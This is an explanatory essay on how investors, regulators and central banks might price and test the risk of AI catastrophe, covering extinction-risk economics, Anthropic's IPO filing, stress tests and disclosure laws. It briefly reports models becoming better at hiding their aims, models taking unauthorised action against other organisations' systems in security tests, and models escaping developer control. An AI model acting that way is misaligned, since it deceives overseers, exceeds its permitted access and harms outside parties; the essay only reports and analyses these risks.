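Interest rates are still a poor warning of extinction, because a half-point rise could come from a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction, slightly faster growth, or heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Borrowing rates were high in late 2026, partly because lenders were alarmed by how much AI companies were spending, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

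The rise in interest rates would also not make a developer more careful. If investors believed that one company was endangering everybody, a hospital borrowing for a new wing would pay the same extra half-point as that company. Chow and colleagues consider share prices even harder to interpret, because success with AI could raise them and the fear of extinction would lower them.

Others dispute that rates would rise at all. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe investments falls almost to zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Maresca's advice to be cautious about reading bond yields as a forecast of AI. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting such AI pushed rates up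 well before it arrived. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, the level of rates is weak evidence of what investors believe.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that the effect of expected economic growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. People who expect cheaper versions of what they already buy may save less. But if they expect AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing, they may save more to afford it.

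### How much risk would informed people accept?

Extinction differs from the $20 trillion accident because investors would bear it in full, along with everyone else. The economist Charles Jones asked how much of this risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of extinction each year that people use it. They should continue as long as:

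yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

The value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so Jones uses a value of 6. The results depend heavily on the chance of extinction, for which he made up two figures:

At 1%: 0.01 × 6 = 6%, less than 10%, so people should use the AI

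At 2%: 0.02 × 6 = 12%, more than 10%, so they should stop at once

At a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should continue until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If risk aversion is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance that humanity dies out is about one in three. If risk aversion is 2, the value of extra wealth falls much faster, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction. Jones finds that people could reasonably accept a much larger risk if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives.

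Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to risk aversion. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, even assuming people are fairly tolerant of risk.

In Jones's model, rich people should be more cautious than poor people because they have more to lose and another dollar benefits them less. With risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes five times the American average values a year of life at 34 times their annual consumption. That person should refuse a 1% yearly chance of extinction unless consumption grew by more than 34% a year. Yet wealthy people have invested heavily in AI developers.

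Many investors presumably think the risk of extinction is far below 1%. But an investor who thought it was 1% might still buy shares in an AI developer, because refusing would not make extinction noticeably less likely. Somebody else would buy the shares, and the investor who refused would face the same danger without the profit. A scenario could therefore persuade every investor that the risk was real and still not change the share price. Reducing the risk would require investors to act together or a government to act for them.

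### Fat tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst cases could dominate any calculation about climate change. His argument depends on how quickly the chance of a disaster falls as its size rises. If it falls slowly, the distribution has a "fat tail". The table applies this idea to an invented AI developer. A harm ten times as large is one-twentieth as likely with the thin tail, but one-fifth as likely with the fat tail.

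| Harm | Thin tail: chance per year | Thin tail: expected harm | Fat tail: chance per year | Fat tail: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | $0.5 billion | 2% | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.025% | $0.25 billion | 0.4% | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.00125% | $0.125 billion | 0.08% | $8 billion |

With the fat tail, more than half of the expected harm comes from the least likely event, which is also the one where owners bear the smallest share. If the developer is worth $1.75 trillion and pays for harm up to that amount, its owners bear about 94% of the expected harm with the thin tail but only 56% with the fat one. Adding a fifth row for $100 trillion would lower the fat-tail figure to 28%. A share price can therefore reflect less of the expected harm as the tail gets fatter.

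Weitzman went further and showed that, under some assumptions, the expected loss has no upper limit. Society would then have to give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special conditions, including that people's welfare falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero. In practice, people accept a small chance of death every time they drive. Robert Pindyck added that a thin tail can also justify spending a great deal on prevention, so the debate over fat tails matters less than it seems.

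Jones avoids the infinite result by treating extinction as the loss of everyone's remaining years, which is enormous but finite. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary, but pointed out that the answer then depends on where the economist sets the limit. An investor who tried to price AI risk would face the same choice, with no past catastrophe to guide the decision.

### Do diversified investors bear more of the harm?

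The example of the $1.75 trillion developer assumes that its shareholders own nothing else. A pension fund may own shares in nearly every large company, including the airlines, banks and shops that an AI catastrophe would damage. The fund might therefore want the developer to be more careful than the developer's own profits would justify.

Suppose that $8 trillion of the $20 trillion of harm would fall on other listed companies. Investors who own the whole market would then count this expected loss:

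0.005 × ($1.75 trillion + $8 trillion) = $48.75 billion a year

That is more than five times the loss to shareholders who own only the developer. A measure that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would save these investors about $24 billion, so they would support it.

The law professor Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in 2020. She calculated that a large asset manager could gain more from reduced climate damage across its portfolio than it would lose on its oil shares. Roberto Tallarita, also a law professor, replied in a 2023 paper that the interests of such funds overlap only partly with those of society. Much of the damage would fall on poor countries, where the funds own little, and on future generations. A fund manager also runs many funds with different holdings and must serve the investors in each, so it can't easily sacrifice one company to help the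 rest.

Both of Tallarita's objections apply to AI. In the example, $12 trillion of the harm still falls outside the stock market, on people's health, homes and public services. A fund that owns the whole market also profits when AI makes other companies more productive, so it has a stake in fast development as well as in safety.

Even a worried fund might have little influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally chooses a majority of the board. The trust may well care more about safety than ordinary shareholders would, but a pension fund can do little except complain or sell. If it sells, another investor buys the shares, as when a fund sells oil shares.

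Diversification addresses part of the problem for accidents that damage the economy but leave most people alive. It doesn't help with extinction, which people would suffer equally however many shares they own.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, one of its researchers resigned and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the resignation note could sink a share sale that might value the company at $2.3 trillion (Duprey, *Chamath Palihapitiya*, 2026).

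In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also wrote that its best models could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were incomplete. According to Nolan, it added that its models had become better at hiding their aims, so it might become less able to measure whether they were safe.

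The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, almost 30% of the document. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the section covered harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. Chakravorti, a business school dean who keeps a register of harms from AI, wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. Like the EU's reporting rules, this would give the public more information without making shareholders pay for the harm.

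Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, thought it played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly presenting problems with controlling AI as ordinary business problems. The passages that Nolan and ABC News quote give neither a probability of catastrophe nor an estimate of its cost. Nolan found a number outside the filing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

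### What the share price showed

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but set the price at $83. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares and raised about $81 billion, a record for a company's first sale of shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, puts the value at $1.3 trillion, perhaps because the two reports counted different classes of share. The shares rose while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

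Within days the shares fell below $83, according to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026).

The sale shows that a company can warn investors of human extinction and of harm too large to insure, and still raise a record sum by selling shares above the planned price. Palihapitiya was wrong to fear that the warnings would make the sale fail. The result is evidence that disclosure alone will not make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

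But the 17% rise does not show that investors ignored the warnings. Since 1980, shares in American companies have risen by almost a fifth on average on their first day of trading, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, because companies and their banks tend to set the offer price low. The warnings also contained little news, since Anthropic had talked about such risks for years and investors could have allowed for them long before October. And investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of.

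Nobody can observe what the shares would have cost without the danger, and the effect could be too small to notice. Suppose investors want a return of 8% a year and expect profits to grow by 4% a year forever. A 0.5% yearly chance of losing everything changes what they will pay for each dollar of next year's profit:

Without the risk: $1 / (0.08 − 0.04) = $25

With the risk: $1 / (0.08 − 0.04 + 0.005) = $22.22

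The shares would be worth 11% less. Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the opening and the close of their first day, so investors could have priced in all of their own expected loss without anyone being able to tell.

### What investors told reporters

Interviews give more direct evidence of what investors were thinking, though only from a few people. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said no, and that the question did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, similarly argues that a warning of extinction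 also advertises the product's power.

A regulator's scenario could have the same effect. If it described an AI system capable of crippling a country's power grid, some investors might conclude that the developer had a very valuable product. This would be less likely if the scenario also described the developer's own losses, such as a court award against it or the revenue it would lose while a regulator kept the model off the market.

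But the investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the talk of doom would lead the government to take a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute their own stakes. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far more about an operational or security failure than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

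Kedrosky and Malek both worry about losses that shareholders would bear themselves. Malek would probably study a scenario about a faulty update closely, because he could avoid the loss by selling the shares before it happened. He would have no such use for an extinction scenario, however accurate.

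## What scenario tests and disclosure rules for AI exist already?

Financial supervisors have begun testing banks against shocks that AI could cause. Separately, California and the European Union require AI developers to report on the catastrophic harm their models could do, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Nobody has combined the tests with the reporting rules. Banks estimate their own losses from AI, but they don't build the most capable models. The developers who do must describe the harm to other people, without having to estimate what it would cost their own shareholders.

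### The Bank of England's exercises

The committee of MPs that asked for AI stress tests in January 2026 also accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the charge in the Bank's reply of 1 April, writing that the Bank's work on AI scenarios would help its broader stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools, for financial firms to use in their own tests.

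The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate markets in which AI agents, meaning systems that act without step-by-step instructions, buy and sell. The danger is that many agents react in the same way. Suppose ten funds use agents built on the same model, each of which sells when a share falls by 3%. Each agent looks prudent when tested alone, but if all ten sell at once, they may turn a 3% fall into a 10% fall. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though this could change quickly. In November the Bank warned that agents could make markets more volatile as their use spread through payments, trading and investment services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

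The Bank of England is running an exercise that includes an AI shock. It examines private markets, where companies raise money outside the stock exchanges and often outside the banks. In the scenario, a global supply and geopolitical shock causes a deep recession, AI companies lose value and AI development is held back, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank is studying how the shock would spread between asset managers, investors and banks, and expects to finish in 2027. It calls this kind of exercise a system-wide exploratory scenario, and has run only one other.

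This method suits a fall in AI share prices because much of the damage could come from investors' reactions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that hedge funds had borrowed much more to buy shares, and that AI companies were taking on debt at an unprecedented pace. For example, a fund might use 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money to buy AI shares worth 100. If the shares fall by 10%, its holding is worth 90 and its own money has halved to 10. To return to holding five times its own money, it has to sell shares worth 40, which pushes the price down further. A bank that tested only its own loans would miss those sales.

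Turmoil caused by AI is also being discussed as a possible subject for the next system-wide exercise. The Bank had not made a decision and had other options, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in a report carried by Claims Journal in October.

The Bank's firmest commitment is to a narrower test. Its November report confirmed that the 2027 operational resilience test would include a scenario involving frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Unlike a capital test, an operational test examines whether a bank could keep payments running during a cyberattack or technical failure, and how it would restore the services that stopped. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

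The authorities also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank is updating the programme in which testers attack a firm's systems the way real hackers would. In July it set up a forum where firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

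The speed of AI progress is a problem for all of this work. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. She suspected that the pace had risen again, and admitted that the advances of spring 2026 had surprised the Bank. At four months per doubling, task length doubles three times in a year, so a scenario written a year before the test would describe models that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the current ones can.

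### American and European supervisors

The Federal Reserve has also begun to write AI scenarios. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, outlined three in November 2026, ranging from faster growth with stable employment to job losses and falling share prices, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Boost US Economy Or Cost Americans Jobs* (2026). Pringle (2026) adds in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that staff are also planning for attacks on critical infrastructure. These scenarios help the Federal Reserve prepare its own policy and are separate from the annual test that sets banks' capital requirements.

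The European exercise that people cite most often is the ECB's 2024 test of how banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack, which wasn't about AI. In the scenario, the attack got past every defence and badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems (ECB, 2024). *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the ECB had put 109 banks through an "AI-powered cyberattack scenario". However, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's executive board, describes the test as one of a severe cyber incident and discusses frontier AI as a later change in the threat.

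The results are still useful, because a bank has to restore its databases no matter who damaged them. The ECB examined 28 of the 109 banks more closely, and by June 2026 banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses it found. That is better follow-up than the climate exercises have had. A bank that can't restore its records could be out of business within days, so its managers had good reason to fix the problem.

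Elderson gives an example of why capital is not enough. In 2023 criminals attacked the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The bank had plenty of money but couldn't settle its US government bond trades normally, and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

He expects AI to make such attacks cheaper and faster. Advanced models can find flaws in software, combine several minor ones into a serious attack, and work out what flaw a published fix repairs. If a bank takes 30 days to install a fix, it is safe when attackers need 40 days to work out the flaw, but exposed for 29 days when they need only one. A scenario based on past attacks would not reflect this change.

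In July 2026 the ECB asked the banks it supervises for plans to deal with AI-driven attacks. It said it would discuss each plan with the bank and compare the plans to find common weaknesses, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI powered cyber threats* (2026). To give banks time, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February.

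The ECB could also have applied a reverse stress test to AI. This kind of test starts from a firm's failure and works back to the events that could cause it, which helps when nobody knows which event to fear. ABBL's *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) explains that the ECB used one with 110 banks in 2026, but for geopolitical risk rather than AI.

The ECB's published analysis covers more risks than its tests do. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that AI share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts and that AI companies are borrowing more. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), a chapter on cyber risk concludes that AI could favour attackers, because it makes attacks cheaper while defence grows more expensive. Banks also have unequal access to the best models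 and depend on outside suppliers.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published a report by its scientific committee in December 2025. Stephen Cecchetti and three co-authors examined how AI could worsen familiar weaknesses, for example if many firms rely on the same few models and so make the same mistakes. Most of their remedies would apply to financial firms and markets, but they also suggested that AI providers should have "skin in the game", meaning they would bear some of the risk themselves.

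### Why these exercises don't reach developers

None of these exercises tests a developer against the harm its own models might cause.

No supervisor's exercise covers an AI developer's decision about whether to pay for a safeguard. Suppose attackers use a frontier model to shut down five banks' payments for three days. The banks spend £200 million on repairs and compensation, shops and workers who can't get paid lose £2 billion, and the developer loses £50 million in cancelled contracts. A bank exercise would reveal the £200 million, and supervisors who worry about the £2 billion could press banks to recover faster. But if the developer could have prevented the attack with a safeguard costing £100 million, it would have had to spend twice what it stood to lose to avoid £2.25 billion in total losses.

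Supervisors do recognise that technology companies are part of the problem. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, wrote to the G20 governments as chair of the Financial Stability Board and called on financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Martin also reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can therefore endanger outsiders before it releases a model, but Bailey's letter doesn't oblige it to estimate that danger.

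Britain has one power that could apply directly to an AI developer. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services would threaten the financial system, and financial regulators then oversee those services. The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. When Breeden replied in April, it had designated no company. Regulators would oversee only the services that a designated developer sells to financial firms. If criminals used its model to make a biological weapon, the regime would not apply unless the financial system was also at risk.

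### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from the harm to the public. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

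- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition covers much of what people fear from AI, but it excludes some large harms. An incident that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would fall below the threshold, and so would a hundred such incidents if they were separate. A model that gradually put millions of people out of work would not count. The law also says that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so an accident that cut a developer's market value by $500 billion but did little other harm would not be a catastrophe under California law. Securities law, by contrast, focuses on investors' losses.

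The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk and who outside the company checks their work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

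Developers also send California some reports that are exempt from its public records law. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, which they often do before release. They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies, so an investor could learn that an incident had happened but not which company was involved.

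A developer can comply with SB 53 by describing its safety tests and the results that would make it add safeguards. It doesn't have to write scenarios, or estimate how likely a catastrophe is or what it would cost. The description may help an expert judge whether the company is careful, but an analyst can't use it to price the risk.

The legislature's original bill for New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments agreed with the governor, Kathy Hochul, brought the law close to California's. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, assess the large developers and publish yearly reports. The office could benefit from the experience of the department's bank and insurance supervisors, who know how to compare firms and follow up on weak answers, but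 the law doesn't require it to run scenario exercises.

### The European code's risk scenarios

The EU comes closest to a scenario exercise for developers. Its AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could spread widely and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect could come, for instance, from damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. In banking, the same term means a threat to the whole financial system.

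A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a developer can meet these duties. Under the code, the developer must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, then models those scenarios, tests what the AI model can do, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

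Suppose a developer considers criminals who use its model to attack hospitals. Its scenario might have a gang find a flaw in hospital software, write a program to exploit it, and then lock patients' records until the hospital pays. The developer tests how much the model helps at each step. Say that 20 gangs try this every year, that 1% succeed without the model and 5% with it, and that a successful attack does €200 million of harm:

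Without the model: 20 × 0.01 × €200 million = €40 million a year

With the model: 20 × 0.05 × €200 million = €200 million a year

The model therefore adds €160 million of expected harm a year. The code allows developers to estimate harm this way, with ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. But it lets them use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead, so two developers could both comply with estimates that can't be compared.

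The code also attaches a consequence to the result. A developer defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk to be within that level. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. This makes the code stronger than the climate exercises, but the developer, rather than a supervisor, writes the scenario and sets the acceptable level of risk. The regulator can challenge the developer's reasoning.

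Under the code, the developer also estimates harm to others and leaves out its own losses. Banks did the reverse in the climate exercises. In the hospital example, the developer's managers would learn about the €160 million, which might shame them into acting or alert the regulator. But that sum would not appear in the company's accounts unless somebody made the company pay.

The full report on each model goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

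| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Close to California's definition | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Developer must write scenarios | No | No | Yes, under the code |
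| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

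A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. If it expected to lose $20 million in sales by publishing an alarming assessment, it would save money by breaking California's law and paying the fine, unless the state found many separate violations or the bad publicity cost it more.

All three sets of penalties apply to breaking the rules, regardless of the harm that follows. A developer that wrote an honest report, took the required precautions and still caused $20 trillion of damage would owe nothing under them. Its victims would have to sue, and could recover only as much as the company was able to pay.

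### Early access for the American government

The federal government has no equivalent of these laws, but in June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so officials could look for dangers. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

In practice the government has gone further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these interventions amount to licensing.

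The withdrawal gave investors a real example of a government taking a developer's best products off the market. A scenario could include a similar order, and shareholders would care about the lost sales even if they ignored the danger to the public. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Investors who don't know what triggers such an order can't tell whether safer models would be less likely to face one, so the threat may lower a developer's share price without rewarding the developer for taking more care.

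### What companies tell investors about AI

The United States has no disclosure rule specifically for AI. Listed companies must describe their material risks, including those from AI, under the same general rules that cover fires or lawsuits. Those rules leave companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic, for example, warned of existential risk in its prospectus without putting a number on it.

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on investors' interests, proposed that companies disclose more about AI. Companies would have to say what they mean by "artificial intelligence", how the board oversees its use, and any material effects it has on their operations and customers. The committee noted that only about 40% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about AI, and only 15% described the board's oversight.

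The proposal applies to companies in general, most of which use AI built by someone else. It would help an investor find out whether a bank had replaced its call centre with chatbots, but it would not require the chatbots' developer to discuss catastrophic risk. The SEC can also ignore the advice, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that existing rules covered the material effects of AI.

In July 2026 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaigners, issued draft recommendations on what companies should tell investors about AI. Like the climate Task Force's recommendations in 2017, they have no legal force, and no government or standard-setter has yet adopted them.

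Meanwhile, companies have begun to write far more about AI on their own. Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and three co-authors examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed with the SEC. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), they found that the share of companies mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as a new regulation or a rival that uses AI better, and increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and errors made by AI.

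The increase is a poor measure of how well investors understand the risk. Many of the passages were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about the risk. A count of mentions, like the Task Force's yearly checks, gives a stock sentence the same weight as a careful analysis. Almost all of these companies use AI but don't develop frontier models, so the figures mostly cover risks to the companies themselves and seldom cover harm they might cause to other people.

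The SEC has punished some misleading statements about AI, but the early cases concerned companies that exaggerated their use of it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. Showing that a company lacks a technology it advertises is easier than showing that it understated the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who run a research project on AI disclosure, think company filings should cover commercial risks and leave out runaway superintelligence. Their view fits the purpose of securities law and the worries investors in AI companies have described to reporters. A company can also describe a commercial risk in figures that outsiders can check later, such as the share of its revenue that depends on one model.

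But catastrophic and commercial risks overlap. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid, the developer would face lawsuits and might have to withdraw the model, which are both commercial risks. A filing on Strauss and O'Reilly's terms could reasonably include them, but it would leave out the losses of people left without electricity, except for any part the company expected to pay.

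## Could anyone write credible scenarios for AI catastrophe?

Some AI catastrophes would be fairly easy to turn into a scenario. American insurers already estimate what they would lose if an attack shut down a large cloud provider, and the outage would cost much the same if the attackers had used AI. An epidemic started with an engineered germ would be harder. A disaster in which an AI system escapes its developer's control would be harder still, because no past event resembles it. In every case, the probability would be the least reliable part of the scenario, since experts' estimates differ many times over. Some of the worst dangers may also be ones nobody has thought of.

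### What climate modellers had to work with

| Input | Climate scenarios | AI catastrophe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical driver | Greenhouse gases trap heat | More training makes models more capable, in ways that are hard to predict |
| Common unit | A tonne of carbon dioxide | Computing operations, a poor guide to danger |
| Past losses | Long records of storms, floods and harvests | Smaller accidents and attacks |
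| Damage function | Several, which disagree widely | None fitted to data |
| Time scale | Decades | Disputed, from a few years to never |
| Agreement among experts | Strong on warming, weak on its economic cost | Weak on both timing and danger |

Climate modellers can calculate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. AI developers can predict fairly well how a model's general performance will improve with more computing power, but not which dangerous skills it will gain.

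Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, count climate among the fields where experts know what can go wrong and have established ways to measure it. This is less true of economic losses than of temperatures and sea levels, as the retraction of the study behind the central banks' damage estimates showed. AI scenarios therefore don't have to meet a very high standard to estimate damage as well as climate scenarios do.

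The lack of past AI catastrophes matters less if AI causes a familiar kind of disaster. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a germ would kill once the scenario specifies how infectious and deadly it is, and insurers know how much money a shop loses when its computers are down for a week. But records of past disasters can't show how much AI raises the chance of another, or whether AI could cause one worse than any so far.

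Nobody has a damage function for AI. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a possible structure for one. The two researchers, who work in the Federal Reserve system, adapt the formula that banks use for loan losses. They multiply the chance that an AI agent does something harmful by the severity of the harm and by its "blast radius", meaning how far it spreads. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sending out a faulty software update, which would reach 10,000 companies and cost each of them $50,000:

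0.001 × $50,000 × 10,000 = $500,000 a year

Nagaraj and Lee call their own numbers illustrative and say that finding real ones is the main problem they leave unsolved.

Estimates based on real evidence might not stay accurate for long. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, an American research institute, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to their plans. By October 2026 Anthropic was warning in its prospectus that its best models could help with such an attack. The harm also depends on how well other people have prepared. A model that can find flaws in hospital software will do less damage once hospitals have fixed them, so a scenario has to describe the defences as well as the model.

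### How far experts disagree

Estimates of the danger from AI are much further apart than estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Climate scientists think doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause 2.5°C to 4°C of warming, and the top of that range is only 1.6 times the bottom.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Participants debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began.

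A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, depending on how the question was worded. Wording mattered even more for forecasts of progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave the same chance by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

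Economists disagree about the effects too. In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, Kerbl, of Austria's central bank, contrasts the forecasts of AI industry leaders with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. Kerbl sees reasons to doubt both. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on scientific discovery, while the industry leaders have to convince investors and chose their work because they believed in it.

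Short-term results have not settled the matter. Both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it is little evidence about whether more capable systems will kill people.

The disagreement is large enough to change decisions. Suppose two experts agree that a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. One thinks its yearly chance is 0.05% and the other thinks it is 0.4%:

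0.0005 × $20 trillion = $10 billion a year

0.004 × $20 trillion = $80 billion a year

A safeguard that costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk would save $5 billion by the lower estimate and $40 billion by the higher one. A regulator would have to choose between the experts or publish both figures.

### Dark speculation

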